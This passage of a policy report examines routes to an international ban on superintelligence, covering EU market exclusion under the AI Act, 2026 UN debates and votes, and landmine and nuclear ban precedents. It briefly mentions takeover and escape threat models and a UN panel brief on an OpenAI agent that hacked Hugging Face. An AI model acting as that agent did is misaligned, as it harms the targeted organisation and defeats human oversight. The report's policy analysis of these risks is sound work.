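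The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, according to the text published by ETO, a technology research group at Georgetown University. The definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, also excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. Lawmakers made these broad exemptions to protect scientific freedom and avoid hindering research.

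The exemption is in tension with the duty to notify the Commission while a model is still in development. One way to reconcile them is to read the duty as applying only to companies that plan to sell the model in Europe. The Act would then have some influence over development, but only while the developer wanted European customers for that model.

Suppose OpenAI trained a model in Texas with 10^28 operations, a thousand times the EU threshold, and used it only for its own AI research. The Commission would have no sale to stop or product to withdraw. OpenAI could keep selling an older, approved model in Paris and spend the income on the secret one. Both dangers that motivate a ban, loss of control and a decisive strategic advantage, could arise without a sale.

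The Act might still cover some internal models. It applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU, so a lab whose Dublin staff worked with an unreleased model might have to comply. But the Act's preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes, unless they are essential to a product for others or affect people's rights. A cautious lab could also deny its European staff access to the model.

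To support a ban, the EU would have to attach its conditions to the company instead of the model. It would then bar a company from selling anything in Europe if the company, or any business it controlled, trained a forbidden model anywhere. The EU already applies a similar rule to fish. Since 2014 it has refused all fish caught by Cambodian vessels, including legal catches, because Cambodia did too little against illegal fishing.

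Such a rule would need a new law, a defence under world trade rules, and a way to find out what labs were doing outside Europe, in Texas for example. The Commission could demand training records as a condition of sale and treat a refusal as a violation. It already has a secure channel for employees of AI companies to report breaches. The rule would also have to cover a seller's investors and business partners, because otherwise a lab could leave its European sales to one company and move its research to another.

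### What the labs would lose

The European share of the frontier labs' business is probably between 15 and 25 percent. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU in the six months to September 2025, when ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users worldwide. The two counts are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that roughly 15 percent of users were in the EU. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned 29 percent of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, though mostly from advertising.

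All non-frontier states together are a much larger market than the EU alone. Alphabet earned about half of its revenue outside the United States, and Anthropic said in 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude was abroad. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so nearly all their foreign users live in non-frontier states. The foreign share of revenue is probably lower than the foreign share of users, because many users abroad pay nothing and American businesses spend heavily on AI. The calculations below assume that the EU provides 20 percent of a lab's revenue and all non-frontier states together provide 50 percent. Either figure could easily be wrong by ten percentage points.

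Exclusion from the EU market would cost an AI company far more than a fine. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a 2026 funding round (Fortune 2026). If they valued each market in proportion to its sales, losing the EU would cut that valuation by about $190 billion. A company with $100 billion in annual revenue could be fined at most $3 billion.

Whether $190 billion would stop a lab depends on what it expects to gain by continuing. Suppose a lab that gives up superintelligence has a business worth C. If it continues, it expects to add value V, after allowing for the chance of failure, but it loses a share s of all its business, present and future. Continuing pays if

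(1 − s)(C + V) > C, which is the same as V/C > s/(1 − s).

If only the EU closes its market, s is 0.2, and continuing pays if it would add more than 25 percent to the company's value. If every non-frontier state closes its market, s is 0.5, and continuing has to more than double the company's value. People who expect superintelligence to transform the whole economy would probably continue in either case.

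Exclusion from the EU market may make AI companies' investors and lenders less confident, because customers' spending eventually has to cover the $670 billion going into American computing clusters in 2026. Without the EU, the remaining customers would have to spend 25 percent more to bring in the same revenue, and without all non-frontier states, twice as much. Exclusion is one of the fastest forms of pressure available to a non-frontier state, because investors could react on the day it is announced, while a shortage of chip-making machines would take years to have the same effect.

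If a lab's revenue doubled every year, a slower rate than OpenAI's in 2025, growth would replace the revenue lost from the EU in about four months and from all non-frontier states in a year. The lab would still earn less than if it had kept those markets.

However, the formula leaves out a reward for complying. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI did not, Anthropic would take over OpenAI's European customers, who could not legally buy OpenAI's better models. The first lab to stop would gain the most, which might help to end the pattern of each lab racing because its rivals do.

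### American pressure and European dependence

The EU has not tested how far it can go against American AI companies. The AI Office has limited staff and money, and competes with those companies for experts. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US government might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commerce. He said the US government had reacted that way when the EU enforced its digital market rules, most recently against Google.

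Anton Leicht, who doubts that treaties can bind the US government, also thinks the EU has missed its best chance. As Schwab and colleagues describe his argument, rules for foreign technology companies used to work partly because the subject attracted little political attention, which is no longer the case for AI.

The companies can also keep their products out of Europe. Bertuzzi expects some advanced models to arrive there a few weeks late while developers deal with the paperwork. Meta went further in 2024, when it denied European users access to Llama models that could process images. A delay of a few weeks does little harm, but European governments would find it hard to explain to businesses why they had permanently lost the best models.

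The US government can also cut off access to those models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone in response. A British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access, according to Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026). IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) reports that the restriction ended after about three weeks.

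The EU relies on other countries for more than 80 percent of its technology and 70 percent of its cloud computing, according to figures from EU institutions that Nolan cites. Nine days before the cut-off, the Commission had proposed a law to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Even if the plan succeeds, Europe will depend on American services into the 2030s.

A threat to withhold models is powerful against a government that wants safer models but still wants to buy them, as the EU does today. It would be much weaker if the EU had already decided to exclude those models. But the United States could also retaliate by withholding cloud services, which European hospitals and banks need even if they never use a frontier model.

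### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Other countries could share the burden of excluding a lab, but few have laws that would let them exclude one. In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues surveyed laws, official guidance and strategies in the EU and nineteen countries, including Japan, India, Brazil and the United Kingdom. They included a document only if it defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or dealt with a risk specific to it, such as loss of control.

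They searched each document and recorded every provision on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They used a language model to find most of the candidate provisions, checked each one against the original text, and had outside experts review the results for every jurisdiction. They also recorded 205 cases in which a search found nothing.

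They found 101 relevant documents with 382 provisions, of which only 85 are binding. The EU and Brazil have more than half of the binding provisions, and ten jurisdictions have none of their own. Testing is the subject of 136 provisions, but only six of those are binding. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to test AI, and only the EU's can act on what it finds.

The survey found even less for a ban on superintelligence to build on. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a particular use of AI, 13 forbid a harmful result, and 24 forbid an ability. None defines how capable a system must be before the prohibition applies.

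Only the EU and South Korea base legal duties on properties of the model itself, such as training compute. South Korea's threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and its rules for the largest models apply only to those that are also state of the art and pose a severe risk. A company could therefore train a model that the EU presumes to pose a systemic risk but that those South Korean rules don't cover.

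These counts describe what governments have written down, which can differ from what companies do. An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", although the survey found no binding provisions in Japan. The survey also leaves out military and national security rules, and it bases its categories partly on the AI Act, which favours the EU in comparisons. Still, most of these governments would need new legislation before they could exclude a lab from their markets. Government purchasing would be an easier place to start. Japan already requires suppliers to test the generative AI they sell to the state.

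### Closing many markets together

Supporters of collective action argue that a lab could give up one market but not all of them. Schwab and colleagues note that developers everywhere would have a reason to comply if several large economies made the same demands. They also describe a dispute over whether the EU could achieve this alone. Some argue that a developer can write extra documents for European customers and sell the same model elsewhere with less paperwork. Others reply that the EU's code of practice requires safety measures in the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much.

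A condition against training superintelligence would avoid that dispute, because a company couldn't comply in only one market if training a forbidden model anywhere broke the condition. The draft agreement for a coalition of middle powers also includes import restrictions.

The coalition would not need every country, because a few rich markets, such as the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Canada and Australia, probably provide most of the labs' foreign revenue. India has many users, but they pay less on average. After the June cut-off, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. He wanted to make Europe less dependent on American AI, but the same governments could also agree on conditions for selling it.

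The United States would try to divide them. It could offer lower tariffs or early access to new models to the first country that reopened its market. Businesses in the other countries would then complain that their competitors had better AI. Japan and South Korea also depend on American troops. Many individuals would get around the rules by connecting through another country, though large companies, which provide much of the revenue, would find that harder to hide.

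Closing markets puts more pressure on companies than on governments. The US defence budget is around $1 trillion a year, so if the US government decided it needed superintelligence for national security, it could replace much of the revenue a lab lost abroad. Chinese labs have even less to lose, because they release many of their best models as free downloads. A European recall could not delete the copies people already had.

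## Statements and votes at the United Nations in autumn 2026

A country with no chips to withhold and a very small market still has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, the same as the United States or China. In September 2026, AI became one of the main subjects of the Assembly's annual debate, in which leaders set out their countries' positions. According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), 128 of 194 delegations spoke about AI, compared with five four years earlier. More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights.

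In autumn 2026, governments signed two declarations on AI and voted on a Russian draft resolution. None of the three texts calls for a ban on superintelligence.

### What the General Assembly can do

All 193 UN members have a seat in the General Assembly. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations, except on internal matters such as the UN's budget. A resolution against superintelligence would not oblige any country, even one that voted for it, to stop a training run.

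The Assembly has already tried to ban one technology this way. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning babies, a practice almost no government wanted to allow. The talks failed because the United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research. In 2005 the Assembly settled for a declaration against all human cloning "incompatible with human dignity", which passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain and China voted against it and continued to allow the research. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could split similarly over research into more efficient training, which MIRI's draft treaty would restrict.

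The Assembly can also open a treaty for signature, but a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. In 1996 the Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 158 votes to 3, after India blocked the text in a smaller negotiating body. The treaty is still not in force because 44 named countries must all ratify it first, and some, including the United States and China, have not.

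A majority can also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. Vanuatu, a Pacific state of about 300,000 people, led a campaign for an opinion on climate change, and the Assembly requested one in 2023. Two years later the court found that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. A small country could lead a similar campaign to ask whether a government must stop companies on its territory from building AI that might kill people elsewhere. The opinion would not be binding either, but courts and governments often cite such opinions.

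Most resolutions begin in one of the General Assembly's six main committees, and every member can vote in all of them. The UN General Assembly's records show that a committee only recommends a text. The Assembly then adopts or rejects it at a plenary meeting. Because the same governments vote both times, the plenary rarely reverses a committee's decision, though a few countries may change their votes or correct mistakes. After a committee vote in 2025, Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia said they had meant to vote in favour, according to the UN General Assembly's list of votes.

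A committee needs only a simple majority to approve a draft resolution. In the plenary, the Charter requires a two-thirds majority for "important questions", which include recommendations on peace and security. Abstentions don't count toward the total. In November, 57 countries voted against Russia's draft. If the same number opposed a resolution on superintelligence, supporters would need 114 votes to reach two-thirds.

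### The Security Council and the veto

The UN Security Council can give orders that every UN member must obey. It has 15 members, and a decision needs at least nine votes in favour. Five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can each veto a decision by voting against it. Either the United States or China could therefore stop the Council from imposing a ban on superintelligence, however many countries wanted one. Abolishing the veto would require an amendment to the UN Charter, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

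If the United States and China both wanted a ban, the Security Council could quickly extend it to the rest of the world. In 2004 it ordered every country, in Resolution 1540, to pass laws against terrorists acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could order every country to register its AI chips in the same way, without waiting for nearly 200 governments to ratify a treaty. It could also authorise force against a country that sheltered a forbidden lab. Without the Council's approval, a military attack on a data centre would be hard to justify under international law, except in self-defence.

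Some states without frontier labs would gain leverage if the Security Council had to enforce the ban. Britain, France and Russia each have a veto there. France and Russia host no frontier lab, and the one in London, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. MIRI's draft gives these three states no vote on its Executive Council, and they could veto enforcement until they got one. Seven of the ten elected members, which serve for two years, could also block a resolution by withholding their votes, because that would leave at most eight of the nine votes it needs.

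Such a refusal would inconvenience the United States and China, but it would not stop them from signing a treaty with each other.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on regulating AI in March 2024, without a vote. It asked governments to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). A superintelligence that nobody could control would presumably pose such risks. But this passage covers only use, so a lab could build one without going against it.

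In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of scientists, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and a regular meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments adopted the resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), by consensus, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The panel reviews research and reports every year to the Dialogue, which the UN scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

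Neither body can make rules, and governments struggled to agree even on what the Dialogue should produce. An earlier draft would have had them negotiate a declaration on priorities for AI governance. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes the weaker version they adopted. Under it, the chairs of the New York meeting will consult governments about "common understandings" and pass the results to a review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding 2024 UN agreement on digital policy.

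The United States broke the consensus in February 2026 by demanding a vote on the panel's 40 members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay cast the other vote against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee's links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank.

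The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach", and said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*). American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China. The allies were willing to outvote the United States on AI, but appointing 40 experts did not threaten anyone's commercial interests.

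The panel could still help with a ban by judging whether scientists agree that superintelligence is safe to build. Under the public statement of 2025, a ban would last until they broadly agreed. A body appointed by the General Assembly would be a more credible judge of this than one chosen by a lab or by the US government. The panel has already begun to study loss of control. In September 2026 it published a brief on the OpenAI agent that had hacked Hugging Face, in which it warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*).

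### A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York, Finland's President Alexander Stubb and Norway's Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre led a joint statement on frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatures from that day, including two from Finland, whose president and prime minister both signed. The signatures represent 20 countries and the European Commission, though some press reports counted 21 or 22 countries. The statement remained open to new signatures.

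The signatories warn that AI may develop faster than people can manage its risks. They make three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures. These should include mandatory tests before a model's release and outside evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to the necessary expertise.
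3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI passes agreed levels of capability.

None of this would stop a lab from training superintelligence. Testing before release does not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research, a gap the EU's AI Act shares. The proposed institution would meet once a model had passed a threshold, but by then the dangerous model might already exist. MIRI's draft would require permission before training starts.

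Even so, an institution that could define thresholds and check whether companies had crossed them would do much of the technical work a ban requires. Governments could later forbid companies from crossing a threshold, instead of just meeting when one did. Changing a working institution in this way would be much easier than building one during an emergency.

The signatories include several countries with leverage over AI, such as the Netherlands, Germany, the UAE and Singapore. Kenya and South Africa also signed. But South Korea, Japan, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and the Congo had not signed by 21 September, and Taiwan is not a UN member.

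The text also promises not to widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, which probably made it easier for poorer countries to sign. The promise would be hard to keep under a ban that restricted chip sales and research, unless the countries with the best models shared what they already had.

### Trump's rejection of international control

The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly that the world needed to prepare for "the responsible pacing of AI". Less than an hour later, President Donald Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Borenstein reported that Trump compared warnings about AI with warnings about climate change, which he considers false.

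Trump also said that the United States would now call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Other leaders continued to call it artificial intelligence. If American officials use "superintelligence" for AI in general, a ban on superintelligence will sound to them like a ban on AI. Supporters of a resolution would need to define the term in its first paragraph. They would have little existing language to copy, because Schwab and colleagues found no capability threshold in any of the prohibitions they surveyed.

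Trump's position matters more than anyone else's in that debate, because most frontier labs are American and the United States has a veto. It concerns international control, not how dangerous AI is. An American president could reject UN rules and still restrict American labs by law, or make a private agreement with China. But nothing Trump told the Assembly suggests that he would welcome a limit written by other countries.

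The other leaders did not ask for a halt either. Stubb, who had just helped launch the September call, said countries could "compete, cooperate or slow down" and that he preferred cooperation. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted a single set of global principles and standards that would also unlock AI's potential. He said AI would be the main focus when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Chairing the group will give Britain influence over the agenda, but the G20 does not make binding law and the United States is a member.

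### The Security Council briefing of 23 September

France held a high-level meeting on AI while it chaired the Security Council in September. The meeting was for discussion, and the Council did not take up a ban. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported warnings that AI could soon improve itself and escape human control.

Four people from outside government briefed the Council: Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) had reported that the two Chinese companies were also expected, but Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026) does not list them among the four speakers it names.

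Bengio described the dangers of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. This resembles the 2025 statement's condition for lifting a ban, but differs on who decides. Altman asked for international standards to measure capabilities and risks, but did not propose giving an international body the power to forbid a training run.

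Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a prohibition on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems that would let governments assess frontier models and verify commitments. Of these proposals, a ban on superintelligence would need verification most. An agreement on biological weapons would not limit how capable models became, but governments could use it to practise inspections on a subject where they already agree.

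The governments' replies differed more. France's foreign minister said AI should not advance faster than people's ability to understand and control its risks, and asked for rules under the UN. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said rapid progress was no reason to pause. A Russian diplomat agreed that humans must keep control but wanted each country to decide how. Each government would then check itself, which would leave inspectors little to do.

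China asked for cooperation, and its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said countries should give equal weight to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarized the Chinese position as a call for shared global governance. At the Council's first debate on AI, in 2023, China had warned that AI should not become a "runaway horse". When the Assembly appointed the scientific panel, China's delegate asked the panel to make capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) a core issue.

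China's position sounds much friendlier to international control than the American one, but it commits China to very little. China does not accept foreign inspectors or a limit on training in any of its reported statements. The General Assembly cannot bind China, and China has a veto in the Security Council. China is also behind the United States in AI, so it gives up less by talking about shared governance than the United States would.

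Other governments could find out more about China's position by proposing a specific resolution, such as one asking for inspections of the largest training sites, because China would have to vote on it.

### The Paris declaration of 9 November

France followed the Council meeting with a gathering in Paris and a declaration on AI safety and security. Six countries signed on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies joined them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Google, Meta and xAI were not among them, nor was any Chinese company. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed.

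The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also promise to publish the results of their evaluations in a standard format, except for sensitive findings. Under a ban, inspectors could use such a format instead of having to compare tests that each lab had designed for itself.

The declaration also commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and to independent evaluation. This promise could be valuable if an authority sets a strict standard. But if the American government sets no limit on how capable a model may be, OpenAI can comply fully in Texas and keep building more capable models.

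Governments and the companies they might restrict both signed the declaration, which is unusual. It describes AI as an unprecedented source of economic, scientific and social progress. The companies' support makes its promises about testing more likely to be kept, and helps explain why it doesn't promise a ban on superintelligence. OpenAI has told investors that it intends to build superintelligence, though Black Forest Labs, Synthesia and the other smaller companies on the list have no obvious reason to oppose a ban.

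### The vote on Russia's draft resolution

In late November, Russia brought its own draft on AI to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft has 13 paragraphs and leaves out military uses of AI, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

The draft supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue and affirms the UN's central role in coordinating discussion of AI. It also calls for technology transfer, stronger "digital sovereignty" and a smaller digital divide between rich and poor countries, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. It contains no ban on superintelligence. Because it excludes military AI, it would not cover a government seeking superintelligence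 for its armed forces.

The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, but reports differ on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, gives 47, while Kommersant, RAPSI and Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) give 42. The higher figure seems more likely because it brings the total to 183 countries, about the same as in the votes on trade and on sandstorms at the same session, while the lower figure brings it to only 178. However, the trade vote also had 47 abstentions, so somebody may have confused the two. The plenary is due to consider the draft in December.

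Countries gave quite different reasons for their votes, according to EconoTimes:

| Speaker | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Objected | The draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before discussions had begun |
| Canada, also for Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural objections |
| United States | Objected | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
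| United Kingdom | Objected | The text did not have consensus |
| Mexico | In favour | Supported the draft but wanted respect for the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | Poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue |
| Cuba | Spoke for a larger role for developing countries | They should help to create AI, use it and set its rules |

The separate process the EU mentioned is probably the review of the Global Digital Compact. The Dialogue's chairs are supposed to consult every government before they send their conclusions to that review. A resolution adopted in 2026 would give Russia's wording an advantage, because diplomats often begin a negotiation by copying sentences from an earlier resolution. Any country that wants to change those sentences then has to argue for the change.

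Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, rejected these objections. He said Russia had removed the most disputed passages after other delegations complained about parallel negotiations, selective quotation from the Dialogue's summary and too much emphasis on open-source technology. In his view, the opponents did not want the UN to prioritize helping developing countries or to express concern about a few companies and states controlling AI. He told Russian state-owned Sputnik that Western countries were using pretexts to delay decisions.

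He has a point about the subject of the dispute, because the United States, which has the leading AI companies, is reluctant to promise technology transfer. But Russia is not a neutral defender of international control. Two months earlier, its diplomat had told the Security Council that each country should decide how to keep AI under human control.

### Governments that signed the call and opposed the draft

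Norway, Canada and Australia signed a call for an international AI institution in September and voted against Russia's draft on the UN's role in November. Eight members of the European Union also signed the September call: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Latvia and Spain. If all eight voted in line with the EU's position, at least 11 of the call's 20 signatories opposed the draft. Five of the six countries that signed the Paris declaration also opposed it. The press reports do not mention how the sixth, Bahrain, voted.

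These governments could reasonably do both. The September call asks for a body that would set standards and enable verification, which Russia's draft would not create. The call also asks countries to build on existing mechanisms, which the EU and Canada thought Russia was interfering with. A government that wants inspectors has good reason to oppose a text that emphasises each country's sovereignty over digital technology.

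These countries were not simply following Washington either. Most of them had supported the scientific panel in February, when only the United States and Paraguay opposed it. American opposition was also a weak signal by November. The year before, the United States had told the Second Committee that it would disengage from most of the committee's resolutions, according to a transcript published by the UN. At the November session it also voted against the text on sandstorms because it mentioned meetings in Tehran.

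The vote still exposed a problem for anyone seeking broad support for a ban. Seventy-nine countries backed a text about getting more AI technology, while the countries that talk most about frontier risks were largely on the other side. A resolution requiring poorer countries to give up research and accept limits on chips, with nothing in return, would probably lose many of the 79. Adding technology transfer could win them over but lose governments that fear helping their rivals. A ban could try to satisfy both groups by offering wide access to existing medical or educational AI while forbidding more capable general models. MIRI's draft allows existing models to stay in use, though it doesn't require their owners to share them.

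Winning some votes might cost much less. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no assured funding to take part in the next Dialogue. Norway and Canada could pay for delegates and technical advisers from every low-income country for less than the price of a few hundred AI chips. This would not guarantee any votes, but governments are more likely to trust a rule if their own experts helped to write it.

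### A resolution that nobody has proposed

No government or national parliament appears to have formally called for a ban on superintelligence. Individual politicians have gone further than their governments. In December 2025, more than 100 British members of parliament and peers supported a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, though such rules could still allow a company to build superintelligence if it met certain conditions.

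Any UN member could submit a resolution proposing a ban at the next session on its own, though a draft with sponsors from Europe, Africa and Asia would have a better chance of passing. The resolution would probably go to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security and already votes on autonomous weapons. It could ask for negotiations on a treaty, or for a halt to training runs above a certain amount of compute until the scientific panel has reported.

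The United States might threaten countries that supported a General Assembly resolution on superintelligence. In December 2017, Trump threatened to cut aid to countries that voted for a resolution criticising the American decision to recognise Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The resolution still passed by 128 votes to 9, with 35 abstentions. The United States did not change its policy, and it opened its embassy in Jerusalem five months later.

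A vote on superintelligence would put pressure on Washington mainly through American politics. If more than 100 countries voted in favor, members of Congress who wanted a ban could cite that support, and the labs could no longer say the rest of the world wanted them to go faster. A divided result like November's would instead let the labs say that other countries disagreed about the danger, even if many had voted no only because of a paragraph on technology transfer.

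## Weapons bans negotiated without the major powers

Governments that cannot get a ban past the American and Chinese vetoes could write their own treaty and hope the two powers join later. Smaller states have done this with landmines and nuclear weapons, even though the main owners of those weapons wanted to keep them, and many now want to do it with weapons that choose their own targets.

### The 1997 landmine ban

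Anti-personnel mines explode when someone steps on them or comes too close, often decades after the war in which soldiers laid them. In 1995 and 1996, governments tried to ban them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. A single objection can block a proposal, so the governments agreed only on weak restrictions.

In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other diplomats by inviting them to return to Ottawa in a year to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Austria wrote the first drafts, and Norway hosted the final talks, where a two-thirds majority could adopt the text. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and refused to sign when the other countries rejected them. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty.

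The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Even so, open trade in these mines almost ended, the number of countries making them fell from more than 50 to about a dozen, and the treaty's members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. American forces have hardly used them since the Gulf War of 1991. The public campaign against mines probably deserves some of the credit, because the United States stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty. Mines were also easier to give up because most armies could manage without them.

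Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured more than 9,000 people in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. The number has since risen. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 casualties in 2025, the most since 2020. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise to Myanmar and Syria, which had civil wars and were not parties to the Mine Ban Treaty.

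Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland decided to leave the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared a Russian attack, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have announced plans to make mines again. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty. Clearance teams destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

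The five countries had given up a weapon that Russia kept, and they changed their minds once they felt threatened. President Alexander Stubb, who later helped launch the September call for control of frontier AI, approved Finland's withdrawal. Members of a superintelligence ban could feel similar pressure if they thought an outsider was close to a decisive strategic advantage. Finland could leave the ban and offer an American lab land and electricity, though it could not build a frontier lab of its own as easily as a mine factory.

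A country can leave the landmine treaty with only six months' notice. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would need about that long to catch up if American labs stopped. A superintelligence ban with the same notice period would give the other members very little time to respond to a withdrawal.

### The nuclear ban treaty

Supporters of a nuclear ban copied the landmine campaign. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences about what nuclear explosions do to people, which moved the discussion away from military strategy. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa then led the push for negotiations, and the General Assembly approved them in December 2016 by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions.

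On 7 July 2017, the negotiators adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The treaty forbids its members to develop, test, make, own, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to help anyone else do so. It came into force in January 2021, 90 days after Honduras became the fiftieth country to ratify it.

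The treaty now has 75 parties, and another 26 countries have signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Its first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration that rejected nuclear deterrence, the idea that nuclear weapons keep their owners safe by scaring off attackers. The members agreed on how to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

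No nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* estimates that the number of warheads available for use rose from 9,272 in 2017 to 9,745 in early 2026. The total including retired warheads is still falling slightly, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. The treaty neither caused the growth in usable warheads, which has more to do with the war in Ukraine and China's military build-up, nor visibly slowed it.

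The treaty has not weakened nuclear alliances. Thirty-three countries rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, and 31 of them vote against the treaty at the UN. Some of the 31 sent observers to the members' first two meetings, but none went to the third, in March 2025. Many of the 33 have become more involved in nuclear exercises since Russia invaded Ukraine.

One possible sign of restraint comes from Kazakhstan, a party to the treaty. In April 2024, Russia fired a test missile at a range it leases there, and Norwegian People's Aid judged that Kazakhstan had broken the treaty by allowing it. No such test appears to have taken place there in 2025, but Russia has been building its own test site, so it may have stopped for unrelated reasons.

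Countries that supply or host the AI industry are split over the nuclear ban. Norwegian People's Aid recorded these positions at the end of 2025:

| Position on the nuclear ban | Countries |
|---|---|
| Party | Chile, Congo, Indonesia, Malaysia, Peru |
| Signed but not ratified | Brazil, Zambia |
| Supports it in UN votes | Rwanda, UAE |
| Undecided | Australia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore |
| Opposed | Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea, United Kingdom |

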